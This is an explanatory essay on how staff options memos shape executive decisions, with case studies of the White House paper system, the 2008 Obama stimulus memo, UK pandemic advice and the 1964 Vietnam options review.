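# How staff options memos have steered executive decisions in government

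## What an options memo is and how it reaches the decision-maker

An options memo is a staff paper that sets out alternative courses of action for an executive to choose from, usually with arguments for each and often with a recommendation. Presidents, prime ministers and ministers make many of their decisions from these memos because they cannot study every question themselves. The principal is the person with the formal right to decide, and the drafter is the person or office that writes the memo or controls what goes into it. The principal usually chooses among options that someone else has worked out, and scholars of government have argued since the 1960s about how much that matters.

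### The parts of the memo

Formats differ from office to office, but most decision papers follow roughly the same order. Suppose that a government subsidy for a ferry to some islands runs out in June. The drafter first states the question in a sentence or two, in this case whether the minister should renew the subsidy. The wording matters, because a drafter who asked how best to keep the islands connected would have to discuss a bridge or an air service. The background comes next, including what the ferry costs, how many people use it, and what the last minister promised. The drafter then lists the alternatives, called the option set, which might be to renew in full, to renew at half the rate for two years, or to let the subsidy lapse. Each option is followed by the arguments for and against it, and often by a note of which departments support it. A recommendation follows if the minister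 wants one. The memo ends with a place for the minister to answer, either a line for initials beside each option or boxes for "approve", "disapprove" and "discuss".

*The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024) is a guide for incoming presidential staff that draws on interviews with former officials. It quotes Alonzo McDonald, deputy chief of staff to President Carter, who wanted a summary of two or three pages that defined the issue precisely, made a clear recommendation, and gave the level of agreement behind it and the few pieces of evidence that had decided it. Jerry Jones, one of Richard Nixon's staff secretaries, recalled that Nixon hated any decision memo longer than a page. A one-page memo with four or five choices has room for a few lines on each.

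### Completed staff work

The boxes at the foot of the page reflect an older idea of what staff owe their superior. Its best-known statement is *The Doctrine of Completed Staff Work* (Lerch, 1942), a memorandum by Archer Lerch, a colonel in the office of the US Army's Provost Marshal General. The *Army and Navy Journal* printed it in January 1942. According to *Completed Staff Work* (2018), a post on a blog about the US Navy, some accounts credit a Canadian brigadier, G.E.R. Smith, who issued the text in 1943. If the date of the *Journal* printing is right, Lerch's version came first.

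Lerch defines completed staff work as studying a problem and presenting a solution in a form that the chief need only approve or disapprove. The staff officer works out every detail and may consult other staff officers, but must not take the details to the chief, however perplexing they are. Ideally he drafts the order or letter that the chief will sign and send to someone else, instead of writing the chief a memo. Before handing it over, he should ask himself whether he would sign it in the chief's place and stake his professional reputation on its being right.

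Lerch admits that this makes more work for the officer, but thinks it should, since it gives the chief more freedom and spares him half-baked ideas and long memos. Executives understandably took to it, because their time is scarce. Phillip Brady, staff secretary to President George H.W. Bush, called presidential time "the most valuable commodity in the world". Lerch says the officer benefits too, since one with "a real idea to sell" will more readily find a market for it, and the chief can adopt the officer's views just by signing the finished paper.

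Read strictly, Lerch's doctrine leaves no room for an options memo. He wants the officer to study and rewrite until only "a single proposed action" remains, the best of all those considered, so the chief never sees the others. An options memo shows the chief some of those alternatives, but the drafter still works out each course beforehand and the chief still only has to mark the paper. A chief who prefers a course that is not on the list must send the staff away to work it up before the subsidy runs out in June.

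### From request to desk

The office of the staff secretary, which dates from 1953, manages this flow of papers in the White House. Tenpas and Hult describe it as the "last substantive control point before papers reach the Oval Office". Jones, who was staff secretary under both Nixon and Gerald Ford, left a fairly full account of how a decision paper moved through the office, and later staff secretaries have supplied missing details. A transport question from the mid-1970s serves as the example here.

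An options memo could begin with a question from the president or a proposal from a department. Nixon wrote questions on yellow legal pads and marked each with the initial of the aide who should answer it. Jon Huntsman, one of his staff secretaries, had forty-eight hours, and often only six or eight, to act on each question. Whoever asks the question can set its limits. The responsible officer on the Domestic Council, the White House staff for domestic policy, then wrote the memo. For transport, that officer was Michael Raoul-Duval. Jones says that such a memo usually contained four or five options, perhaps with sub-options. At this stage the drafter can add, reword or remove options without anyone outside the office knowing.

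The draft then goes out for clearance, which means that other offices receive it for comment or consent. The staff secretary decides which offices. Jones worked from a checklist of the usual recipients, such as the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the economic staff, and added others as the subject required. The president might ask to hear from a particular person, but otherwise the staff secretary had, Jones says, "almost total authority" over the list. Replies were due by the close of business two days later. "The job of the staff secretary is to kill ideas," Jones told his interviewer, and he chose recipients partly because they were likely to oppose the idea. A Domestic Council scheme went to OMB, and a Treasury scheme went to the Commerce Department. If the opposing office could not kill the idea, it was worth pursuing, and if the two sides still disagreed, the president heard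 both. Sending everything to everyone would be too slow, so somebody has to choose, and an office left off the list gets no chance to change the paper. Tenpas and Hult call these choices "inevitably political".

When the comments come back, the drafter revises the memo, and how honestly he does so depends on whether anyone checks. James Cicconi, Brady's predecessor under Bush, had the commenting offices send their remarks to him and copy the memo's author. If the author had ignored a comment, Cicconi or his staff asked why, and Cicconi could overrule him if the answer was unsatisfactory. Cicconi described himself as an "honest broker", meaning an official who must present all serious views fairly before giving his own advice. Most of the evidence that staff secretaries behave this way comes from staff secretaries themselves, who are likely to remember themselves as neutral. The chief of staff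 can also step in. One former staff secretary recalled a chief who often called the senior advisers into his office to narrow their differences, which, when it worked, presumably left the president with less disagreement to read about.

The staff secretary then puts a cover note on top, a short paper that summarises the longer one and often advises on it. Jones's version listed who had seen the memo and what each person recommended, as briefly as possible, which for Nixon meant a few sentences. A later staff secretary condensed six or seven pages to a six-by-nine sheet with the main issue, the decision required and each participant's position. A president short of time may read little beyond that sheet. The US Army had a similar practice. In *Engineer Memoirs*, an officer recalls that the Chief of Staff's own staff attached comments to papers from senior generals but removed them before returning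 the papers. A lieutenant general would see the decision written on his paper but not that a lieutenant colonel had disputed his recommendation, so he could not answer the objection.

Staff sometimes hold a finished memo until the president has time for it. Cicconi learned that Bush understood long analyses he read during the working week, but got far more from them at Camp David, the presidential retreat, on a weekend morning, alone with his coffee. A long paper on Middle East peace strategy might come back with notes all down the margins. Brady said he would hold back think pieces altogether while the president was dealing with the Gulf War, even if that upset the office that had produced them. Once the president has marked his choice, the staff secretary returns the paper to the officer who sent it in, and that officer makes sure the decision is carried out. Jones called this part of the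 job a "conveyor belt".

Some papers never enter the system. In the first Bush White House, certain national security matters went to the president through the national security adviser, the post from which Henry Kissinger had run his own paper system under Nixon. Other documents arrived with instructions that only the president, the chief of staff and the national security adviser should see them. Brady would then call the sender and ask whether anyone else should know about them.

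### The British submission and the cabinet paper

The nearest British equivalent is the ministerial submission, a paper of a few pages from civil servants to their minister. It generally puts the recommendation and deadline at the top and the options and arguments below, so it resembles Lerch's single proposed action more than an American memo with five choices does. Finance officials, lawyers and other interested teams comment on the draft. The submission then goes to the minister's private office, the small group of officials who manage the minister's diary and papers. They can send back a muddled draft, ask for more options or attach a note, and the minister's political advisers may add their own view. The minister often reads the submission in the evening, from the red box of papers that the private office packs, and the private secretary passes the answer back to the civil servants.

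In a cabinet paper, one minister puts a proposal to colleagues who share responsibility for the result, so there is no box for a single decision-maker to tick. The sponsoring department normally settles the text with the Treasury and other affected departments before the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and the cabinet, circulates it. Ministers therefore tend to receive one proposal with most of the objections already dealt with, whereas an American president might see many of the same disagreements set out as rival options.

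### The bureaucratic politics school

Scholars of the bureaucratic politics school explain decisions as the outcome of bargaining among officials with different interests, and they treat this handling of paper as part of how governments decide. Much of the school goes back to Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Harry Truman's White House. He argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that a president can get rather little done by command and has to persuade people who hold power of their own that what he wants is also what their jobs require. Neustadt also warned presidents against relying only on their staff's summaries, because these leave out telling details.

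Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, built on Neustadt and set out three ways of explaining the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962, after the discovery of Soviet missiles there. In Model I, the rational policy model, the nation acts like a single person who weighs the alternatives and picks the best. In Model II, government action is the output of large organisations that follow their routines. For instance, a CIA agent in Cuba sighted the rear of a missile on 12 September, but his report took the usual nine days or so to reach headquarters. It arrived two days after the intelligence chiefs had concluded that the Soviet Union would not place offensive missiles in Cuba. In Model III, bureaucratic politics, officials with separate jobs and unequal power push for different outcomes, and the result may be something that none of them intended. John McCone,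 the CIA director, suspected the truth and sent telegrams about it from his honeymoon, but his deputy was reluctant to circulate them because he knew that Kennedy had received the idea coldly. Allison expanded the paper into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

Two of his observations apply to options memos. First, officials below the top frame most problems and specify most alternatives, and every incentive pushes them to become advocates. Second, he uses the aphorism "where you stand depends on where you sit", meaning that an official's post largely predicts his position. Schub has since narrowed that second claim in *Informing the Leader*. He argues that an adviser's post affects the information he stresses and the uncertainty he expresses, but not the policies he promotes, and he tested this theory on 5,400 texts from American Cold War crises. His version may be more useful to people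 who read memos, because slanted information is harder to spot than a slanted recommendation.

Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon under Robert McNamara, warned against taking the arguments in memos to the president as their writers' real beliefs. He did so in Time's *The Rules of the Game*, which followed the leak of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War. The writers meant to persuade, and they often agreed on a common rationale beforehand in case their differences made the president unwilling to act. Lyndon Johnson's wish for consensus made this worse, because officials looked for a compromise that everyone could live with. The formal papers also rarely mentioned domestic politics, because officials expected them to become public one day and kept such thoughts for notes to a boss or a friend.

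*The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments* (1972), by Halperin and his former Pentagon colleague Leslie Gelb, describes a case in which officials avoided clearance altogether. In 1961 the CIA needed President Kennedy's approval for a landing by Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. The agency's director, Allen Dulles, and his assistant, Richard Bissell, stressed how sensitive the operation was and persuaded Kennedy to leave out most of the experts at the State Department and in the CIA itself. They presented their case in person and took every paper away, so that nobody could analyse the proposal afterwards. They also assured Kennedy that if the landing failed, the exiles could fight on as guerrillas in the nearby mountains. But fewer than a third had any guerrilla training, and an almost impenetrable swamp lay between the beach and the mountains. A reviewer with reason to oppose the plan, of the kind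 Jones looked for, might have noticed the swamp. Gelb and Halperin were arguing a thesis and chose their cases to suit it, and critics say that Halperin and Allison both give too little weight to the president's own power to choose.

An official can try to steer a decision at every stage of this process. He can drop a course of action before anyone writes the memo, or place the option he favours in the middle of three, where people are somewhat more likely to pick it. The drafter's wording, omissions and summary can also influence the choice, as can the cover note and control over which papers reach the principal and when. But the official has to allow for a principal who expects the memo to be slanted, and one who has already decided may ignore all of it.

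## How possible courses of action are dropped before the memo is written

Dropping a course of action early is harder for the principal to notice than the other ways of steering a decision. A minister who suspects slanted wording can challenge it, but a memo with two options looks the same whether or not staff dropped a third.

Officials can leave out options without meaning to mislead the minister. Those asked only whether to renew a ferry subsidy, for example, have no reason to work out what a bridge would cost. If someone suggests a bridge, a finance official may judge that the government will never fund it, and the drafter leaves it out to save the minister's time. Or the transport department wants to renew the subsidy in full, the finance department wants it to lapse, and the two agree on half the rate for two years before either writes to the minister. She then gets a memo with one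 option and no mention of the disagreement.

Staff have to drop some options before they write a memo. There are many ways to move people on and off an island, for example, and a minister who wants one page cannot read about all of them. So an omission alone is little evidence that staff steered the decision. It matters more whether the minister would have made the same cut. That is usually hard to find out, because there is rarely a written record when someone drops an option in conversation. Historians can trace how officials narrowed the Vietnam options in 1964 because so many drafts survive. For the American economic stimulus of 2009, one earlier draft shows what was dropped.

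### The stimulus memo of December 2008

In December 2008, with the United States deep in recession and Barack Obama five weeks from taking office, his economic advisers prepared a 57-page memo for him. It covered the banks, the carmakers, foreclosures and, above all, a stimulus, a package of tax cuts and government spending to end the recession and raise employment. Lawrence Summers, his chief economic adviser, sent it to him on 15 December, according to a commentary from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Christina Romer, the incoming chief White House economist, and Peter Orszag, the incoming budget director, contributed to it. Ryan Lizza of *The New Yorker* released the memo in January 2012. Its stimulus options ranged from about $550 billion to just under $900 billion.

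A month later, Scheiber (2012) published an earlier version in *The Memo that Larry Summers Didn’t Want Obama to See* and compared its stimulus section with the final version's. The two are very similar, but the final version omits a paragraph in which Romer estimated the cost of closing the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce at full employment. She calculated that closing the gap by the first quarter of 2011 would take about $1.8 trillion over two years, in a feasible mix of spending, tax cuts and transfers to state and local governments.

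Romer showed Summers this estimate late in the week before the memo was due, and he dismissed it as impractical. She spent the next day or two on a compromise and over the weekend sent him a draft with three options of about $600 billion, $850 billion and $1.2 trillion. At first Summers gave her every sign that all three would go to Obama. Then, with less than a day left, he told her he was inclined to strike the largest. "$1.2 trillion is nonplanetary," he said, using his word for ludicrous. "People will think we don't get it."

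Slate's *Why $1.8 Trillion Was Never on the Table* (2012) reports that Summers did not dispute Romer's economics, but left her $1.8 trillion figure out of the memo because he thought including it would be poor bureaucratic politics. He expected Congress to reject even $1.2 trillion immediately. Obama's political staff were convinced that anything close to a trillion was hopeless, and Summers feared that he and Romer would look oblivious to them if they asked for more.

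Romer thought $1.2 trillion was already a pragmatic middle ground, and that Obama should understand all the trade-offs he faced. But Summers had far more experience of government, and she was reluctant to second-guess him on politics. She protested and then let it go. Orszag opposed the larger figure, but he said afterwards that Obama should have seen it, with the arguments for and against, because a senior member of the team wanted him to. "I do not think it's the role of the economic team to play politics," he said.

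Romer had made the first cut herself, hoping to get something past Summers, and by the time he struck out $1.2 trillion, her original figure was no longer under discussion. The largest option Obama read about was less than half of what she thought would restore full employment. The cuts also changed how $850 billion looked, from the middle of three figures in Romer's weekend draft to the larger of two basic choices in the final memo.

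The advisers took Obama through the memo on 16 December. Romer mentioned that she would prefer more than a trillion, and Summers acknowledged that bigger would be better, but both spoke in passing, and one adviser present did not remember it as part of the discussion. They discussed $600 billion and $850 billion, and settled on a proposal of nearly $800 billion. Scheiber concludes that nothing in the memo or the meeting would have made Obama suspect that this was arguably a trillion dollars too small. This slightly overstates his evidence, since Obama did hear that one of his economists wanted more than a trillion. But Obama did not see her calculation on paper beside the other options, where he would have had to give a reason for rejecting it.

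There is a good case for what Summers did. Scheiber accepts that Obama was never going to propose $1.8 trillion and that Congress was certainly not going to pass it. Advisers also need politicians to trust their political judgment, and Summers was asking them for a very large sum. Romer later said the most important aim was to get Obama to back a plan as large as $800 billion. If a bigger number would have discredited the whole team, leaving it out may have protected the $850 billion.

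But this defence depends on a guess about Congress and Obama's political staff that Obama was better placed to make than his economists. He might also have used the larger figure without proposing it, for instance by planning early for a second package. Scheiber claims only that Obama might have felt more urgency if he had known how far he was from the ideal.

The administration later said that its advisers knew the stimulus should be larger but had to face political reality. In Truthout's *Memo Sheds Light on Debate Surrounding US Stimulus*, a commentator to whom Lizza had shown the final memo said it does not read like that at all. If he is right, Obama could easily have mistaken the $850 billion figure for his economists' view of what the economy needed, when it was partly Summers's view of what Congress would accept.

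Other critics doubted the figures. Baker (2012), in *Invisible Bond Vigilantes Attack the White House*, points out that the memo's economic projections proved far too optimistic. If Romer based her estimate on the same projections, then $1.8 trillion was also too low. The Hoover commentator doubted that the team could estimate how much government spending speeds up growth. A reader who shared his doubts might have wanted a much smaller package, but the memo's smallest option was about $550 billion. No published draft contains a smaller one, so it is impossible to tell whether someone dropped such an option or nobody thought of it.

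Scheiber does not name the source who gave him the draft, and he reconstructed the conversations from participants who had had three years to think about how the stimulus turned out. The missing paragraph is the best-supported part of his account, because readers can compare the two versions.

### Questions that the British government did not ask

Summers knew which option he was cutting, but in British pandemic planning some options never reached a draft because nobody had asked the experts about them.

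*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), published in July of that year, found that in the years before the pandemic UK ministers did not receive "a broad enough range of scientific opinion and policy options". It also found that they did not sufficiently challenge the advice they did receive. Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry into the United Kingdom's handling of Covid-19. The inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, published in November 2025, has a chapter on the advice ministers received during the pandemic.

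Much of the trouble began with how the government asked for advice. The health department sent questions to standing committees of scientists, who answered them. Sir Peter Horby, who chaired the committee on new respiratory viruses (NERVTAG) from 2018, told Hallett that the department very largely set the content of the meetings and did not encourage members to look beyond its requests. Wendy Barclay, a virologist on the same committee, said that ministers and officials had filled the agenda with tasks, leaving members no time to think about viruses other than influenza or about the full range of responses. Sir Andrew Pollard, who chaired the committee on vaccination, knew of no request from the department to consider planning for a pandemic of anything but influenza, although the committee had the expertise.

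Influenza was a real danger, and each request was probably sensible by itself, but together they left ministers with little to choose from. The government's only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011, dealt with a single type of pandemic, and Hallett says that its writers did not adequately consider how to prevent one. She particularly emphasises the lack of a system for testing people, tracing their contacts and isolating the infected that the government could expand in an emergency. The idea came up repeatedly in exercises that officials ran between 2003 and 2016, but nobody turned it into something a minister could order. This kind of early omission is harder to correct than the one in Obama's memo, because staff can produce a bigger spending figure overnight but cannot build a testing system that quickly.

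Hallett also found that the committees' advice was weighted towards biomedicine, and that no comparable experts advised on the economic and social effects of fighting a pandemic. Sir Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, told her that policy makers need to hear what a lockdown might do to businesses, education and other areas of health. Without that advice, a minister comparing a strict measure with a mild one would have learned much more about the infections each might prevent than about the economic and social harm each might do. The scientists said they could not fill this gap without going beyond their expertise, and Hallett agreed.

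Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, who chaired NERVTAG from 2014 to 2017 and then became deputy chief medical officer for England, defended the old arrangement. He argued that a government committee should answer only what it is asked, and that departments should think harder about their questions. He has a point, since a committee that picks its own questions takes over part of the minister's job. Sir Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer, suggested that committees spend about 80% of their time on the government's questions and 20% on others. Hallett agreed with Whitty, partly because the people who make the requests may not know how to frame them.

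Ministers can do something about this themselves. Sir Oliver Letwin, a Cabinet Office minister until 2016, thought it absurd to suppose that someone with his lack of expertise could overrule scientists. He later wished he had asked himself, "Have they asked the right questions?" He thought perhaps only an amateur could ask that.

All of these witnesses were explaining, after a disaster, why they had not been better prepared, and a narrow brief is a convenient explanation. But Van-Tam approved of the committees' work, so he had no such reason to describe it as narrow, and his description matches Horby's.

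The boundaries between committees also left gaps. NERVTAG dealt only with respiratory viruses, and did not advise on theoretical future ones. A second group covered diseases that pass between animals and people. A third advised on dangerous pathogens but had no remit to look out for new threats. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies coordinated the scientists during an emergency, but nobody did so between emergencies. Barclay said she had assumed, without knowing, that other groups were discussing what hers did not. The UK government has since reported significant changes to its crisis structures in response to Hallett's findings. The new structures may close these gaps, but they will have boundaries too, and where those fall can affect which options are dropped.

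### How the organisation chart chooses

Students of legislatures knew by 1986 that whoever decides the order of the votes can affect which proposal wins. That year, in *Agenda Control, Organizational Structure, and Bureaucratic Politics*, the political scientist Thomas Hammond argued formally that an organisation chart works in much the same way, because it determines which officials compare which options before anything reaches the top. The same people with the same opinions can reach a different decision under a different chart.

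For example, an executive and their two division heads might rank four possible policies, *w*, *x*, *y* and *z*, as follows.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Head 1 | *z* | *y* | *x* | *w* |
| Head 2 | *y* | *x* | *z* | *w* |

Each head receives two of the policies, sends the one he prefers to the executive and discards the other. The executive chooses between the two she receives.

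Suppose that head 1 compares *w* with *x*, head 2 compares *y* with *z*, and each sends the executive the option he prefers. She receives *x* and *y* and picks *x*, her second choice. If she reorganises so that head 1 compares *w* with *z* and head 2 compares *x* with *y*, she receives *z* and *y* and picks *y*, her third choice. Nobody changed his mind or misled her, and both times she picked the better of the two options she received.

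The executive can divide the four policies between the two heads in six ways. Three of them lead to *x* and three to *y*. None leads to *w*, her first choice, because both heads rank it last and whichever one receives it will discard it. She can improve her result by moving the boundary between the divisions, but she cannot get *w* with these two heads.

Clearance would not help her much either. Jones's habit of sending drafts to likely opponents protects an option that one office likes and another dislikes. But neither office head wants *w*, so they have no disagreement about it to report.

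The example depends on strict assumptions. The list of policies is fixed, each head sends up exactly one, he chooses by his own taste alone, and the executive can choose only from what she receives. The last assumption fails most obviously. If she knows about *w*, she can ask for it and get her first choice. Obama could have done this, because Romer had mentioned a figure above a trillion in the meeting. The British ministers were worse off, because their scientists had not had time to think about some of the alternatives. The executive could also ask the heads for both of their policies, or a rule could require them to send both, but she would then have to compare all four herself. Or she could appoint a head who shares her liking for *w* and make sure that *w* goes to him.

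Heads may also consider how she will choose among the options they send. Suppose that head 1 compares *w* with *y*, and head 2 compares *x* with *z*. If both send up the option they prefer, she receives *y* and *x* and picks *x*. Head 2 would rather she picked *y*, his favourite. If he knows her tastes, he can send up *z* instead of *x*, and she will choose *y*. Here *z* is a straw option, one included so that she will reject it. A head who cares more about pleasing her than about the policy might instead send up *w* because he guesses that she wants it. Summers made a similar guess about Congress and Obama's political staff, which led him to take an option out.

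Hammond shows by logic that the organization chart can change a decision when everyone behaves as he assumes, but he does not show how often officials do. Orszag, by his own later account, would not have behaved that way. He disliked the larger stimulus but believed Obama should see it, so if Romer's draft had gone through him instead of Summers, the $1.2 trillion option would probably have reached the president-elect.

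## The three-option memo with a favoured middle course

Summers changed how the $850 billion stimulus looked by taking an option away. A drafter can also make the option he wants look moderate by adding more extreme ones on either side. Suppose an official wants to renew the ferry subsidy at half the rate for two years. He might ask the minister to choose between ending the service in June, renewing at half the rate, and guaranteeing the full subsidy for twenty years. She will not strand the islanders, and she knows the finance department would never accept twenty years, so she picks the half rate. The official more or less settled the answer by offering two alternatives she would reject, even though she compared all three options as a careful minister should.

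In Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, an extract from his memoir *White House Years* (1979), Henry Kissinger writes that a government department forced to offer options will typically put its own choice between "two absurd alternatives". He jokes that a decision-maker who knew nothing could satisfy his departments by "blindly choosing Option Two" whenever they sent him three. Kissinger had an interest in saying so, because loaded memos from the departments helped justify the paper system he ran. He names no department or memo, so the passage is better evidence of what a president's advisers suspect than of what departments do.

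Leslie Gelb and the political scientist Richard Betts describe the same arrangement in their book *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979), in a passage that The National Interest's *"Option C" and Other Gimmicks* (2013) reprints. During the Vietnam War, they write, officials produced "policy papers loaded with false options", with humiliating defeat at one end, total war at the other and "Option B" between them. Kissinger describes this as a department tricking the president, but Gelb and Betts describe it as a way of giving officials room to find a position that hawks and doves can both accept, which can happen without anyone meaning to deceive the president.

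A sensible course often lies between two worse ones, so a favoured middle option does not prove either account. It helps to ask whether anyone in the government wanted the outer options, and whether the drafters worked them out as carefully as the middle one. Enough drafts and minutes survive from the American review of Vietnam policy in late 1964 to examine both questions.

### Nine options in October

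In the autumn of 1964 the United States had military advisers in South Vietnam but had not yet sent combat units or begun sustained bombing of North Vietnam. The South Vietnamese government was losing ground to the Viet Cong, communist guerrillas backed by the North. An earlier presidential directive, NSAM 288, had committed the United States to keeping South Vietnam independent and non-communist.

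On 5 October George Ball, the under secretary of state, sent a long memo to Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, and McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser. He set out four options: continue as before, take over the war, bomb the North, or work for a political settlement. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, another official recalled that Johnson had asked Ball for the memo at a meeting two days earlier. Neither Johnson's diary nor Rusk's appointment book shows such a meeting. If the recollection is right, Johnson sought doubts about the war before anyone sent him a list of options.

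The official was William Bundy, McGeorge's brother and the assistant secretary of state for the Far East. On 19 October he circulated a 42-page paper of his own, which contained, he said, "all the apparent heresies" he could think of. It had five options:

- A, to continue present policies indefinitely
- B, to put systematic military pressure on North Vietnam
- C, to continue, but wink at talks among the Vietnamese themselves
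- D, to continue, but take the initiative in negotiating
- E, to continue, add a believable threat of force, and then negotiate

Ball and Bundy had listed nine options between them, with a good deal of overlap, and four led towards negotiations or a settlement. Nobody discussed the papers formally until 7 November, when they went to a new committee that Bundy chaired.

### How A, B and C grew alike

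On 1 November, two days before the presidential election, the Viet Cong shelled the American airbase at Bien Hoa, killing four Americans and destroying five bombers. Johnson did not retaliate, but he appointed an interagency Working Group to re-examine the policy and bring him alternatives. *Military Pressures Against NVN* (North Vietnam), the Pentagon Papers volume on these weeks, follows the group's drafts closely. The group was given a week or ten days but took about three weeks. William Bundy and John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, drafted the paper on the options. Vice Admiral Lloyd Mustin represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

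The group first had to say what the United States wanted. In his early drafts, Bundy gave a fallback position alongside the commitment in NSAM 288. Under the fallback, the United States might hold South Vietnam together just long enough to strengthen other parts of Asia, and might fight hard enough to keep its reputation mostly intact after a defeat. He warned on 8 November that nobody could guarantee a non-communist South Vietnam without risking a ground war on the scale of Korea, and possibly the use of nuclear weapons. According to one early draft, much of the world had written the country off in 1954.

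Mustin called this reasoning "sour grapes" and wrote that the Joint Chiefs saw no further fallback position in Southeast Asia. In its final paper the group kept the wording of the fallback, which lowered the government's aims, but discussed only its drawbacks. Because the group was measuring every option against the aim of keeping South Vietnam, an option that gave it up could hardly do well after that.

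The group had by now reduced the options to three and relettered them. Over the following weeks each of the three changed.

| Option | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Present operations, with reprisals for major attacks | The same, with the possibility of small operations against North Vietnam and its supply routes in Laos |
| B | Steadily heavier attacks on North Vietnam, meshing at some point with negotiations | Attacks of similar weight at a faster, less flexible pace, with prolonged resistance to negotiations |
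| C | Milder attacks, with an early willingness to negotiate | A wider range of targets, and an opening position that demanded everything the United States wanted |

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, complained that the stiffer C differed little from B, except that the United States would declare itself willing to negotiate and unwilling to carry the attacks through to the end. The CIA's member expected the North Vietnamese to confuse the two. By late November all three options included military pressure on the North. All three also ruled out negotiations for the time being, because the terms the United States would offer were, the Pentagon historians judged, entirely unrealistic.

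The group's intelligence panel had reported that the Viet Cong drew most of their strength from inside South Vietnam and that air attacks had little chance of breaking the North's will. Mustin found this too "negative", and the group toned it down. Even the original report would not have helped anyone choose between B and C, since it gave reasons to doubt both. The report would have mattered more if the paper had offered some course other than bombing the North or carrying on as before.

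The historians could not establish from the documents why the options changed. They suggest that the drafters may have made B faster to keep it distinct from the stiffer C, and also to make it unattractive to their superiors. The change puzzled Mustin, who wrote on 14 November that the Joint Chiefs could carry out B but had never recommended anything so inflexible, since all their plans allowed the government to suspend the attacks whenever it wished. After reading the group's draft of 17 November, the Chiefs declared that B was "not a valid formulation of any authoritative views" known to them. Readers would still have taken B for the military's choice.

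The Chiefs also pointed out that withdrawal was implicit in the paper but that nobody had identified it as a separate option. They proposed a list of five courses:

1. withdraw as gracefully as possible
2. Option A
3. Option C
4. C with a decision in advance to see it through
5. an intense campaign in place of B

The military did not want to withdraw, and thought that only the fourth and fifth courses were likely to succeed. Option C is still in the middle of their list, but their two preferred courses are now on one side of it and withdrawal is two steps away on the other, so it looks rather less like a natural compromise.

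### The case for C

The Working Group preferred C. (The Pentagon volume's chronology lists B, but its narrative and the remarks of McGeorge Bundy and McNamara at the time indicate C.) The group justified C mostly by comparing it with A and B. Option A would annoy no foreign government, but if it failed it would leave an impression of American ineptness. Option B risked sharp condemnation abroad, and C, the group wrote, "would probably be in between in both respects". The group thought C was easier to control than B and less likely to start a major war, and more likely than A to achieve at least part of what the United States wanted.

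On its own, C looked poor. The group judged that B had the best chance of achieving American aims, and that at best it might restore the 1954 agreements, which had ended the previous war in Vietnam. The best it expected from C was that North Vietnam might pretend to comply and wait for another chance to subvert the South. C differed from the other options in its early willingness to negotiate, and William Bundy called early negotiations "the least satisfactory part of the present script" just before he presented the paper to his superiors. Gelb and Betts stress that a middle option placates people who disagree, but this one also seems to have persuaded the people who wrote it.

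The group gave Option A little attention, although its notes on A included some of the best arguments for leaving Vietnam. If A failed, the group wrote, everyone would see that Saigon was to blame, and the United States would be less implicated than if it had tried B or C and failed. The group thought the most likely outcome was a deal among the Vietnamese, after which a united communist Vietnam would return to its traditional hostility to China and limit its ambitions to Laos and Cambodia. This is roughly what happened after 1975. The group listed these points as A's "sole advantages" and warned that Thailand would then come to terms with China.

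### What Johnson heard on 19 November

Johnson met his advisers on 19 November, while the group was still revising its draft. An aide, James Thomson, wrote up the discussion five days later in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record of a Meeting, White House*. Rusk told the president that the planners were concentrating on three broad alternatives: a negotiated settlement on any basis obtainable, a sharp increase in military pressure on North Vietnam, and an "in between" course of increased pressure with the channels for talks kept open.

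Johnson asked to hear the three options again, and this time William Bundy described them. Option A was now to continue the present course, with reprisals for any further attacks like the one on Bien Hoa. Option B was a "hard/fast squeeze" on the North. Option C was a slow, controlled squeeze meant to lead to negotiations. Bundy's B and C corresponded to Rusk's second and third alternatives, but a negotiated settlement was no longer among the options, and the record does not show that anyone remarked on its absence.

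Rusk may simply have been careless. The Working Group expected A to end in some sort of deal, and its paper allowed for South Vietnamese leaders opening their own talks, in which case the United States might stand aside or go to a conference to cover its retreat. Rusk could have been describing where A would lead, while Bundy described what the Americans would do. But a president who read Rusk's version would have had to consider giving up the American aim, and one who read Bundy's would have thought he could carry on.

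McGeorge Bundy then told Johnson that the working levels were increasingly concentrating on C and would go on doing so unless the president indicated otherwise, which does not fit well with the idea of a plot. McNamara agreed that the planners were all leaning that way, but said that work on B was well advanced too. Bundy added that work had not advanced on the "devil's advocate" exercise, which was meant to make a persuasive case for negotiating and withdrawing. Rusk and William Bundy replied that Ball had made some progress on it, but somebody noted that he had been busy with other assignments. Rusk assured the president that they would not let "irresistible momentum" develop behind one option to the exclusion of the others.

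So Johnson knew, eleven or twelve days before he had to decide, that his staff favoured one option and that nobody had finished the case for leaving. Thomson does not record him asking for that case. The president insisted that his advisers make no firm decision without the military, because he could not face the leaders of Congress on such a subject without having fully consulted the military. At about this time Ball wrote a paper on how to arrange an international conference through the British and the Soviets, but he meant it for use if the Saigon government was about to collapse.

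### From three options to one recommendation

The State Department's *Proceedings of the NSC Working Group on Vietnam, November 1–December 7* shows that William Bundy revised his summary of the options paper after the White House meeting, and changed seven more pages on 26 November because of comments made two days before. No copy of his first version of the summary has turned up, so nobody can check exactly what he altered after talking to the president.

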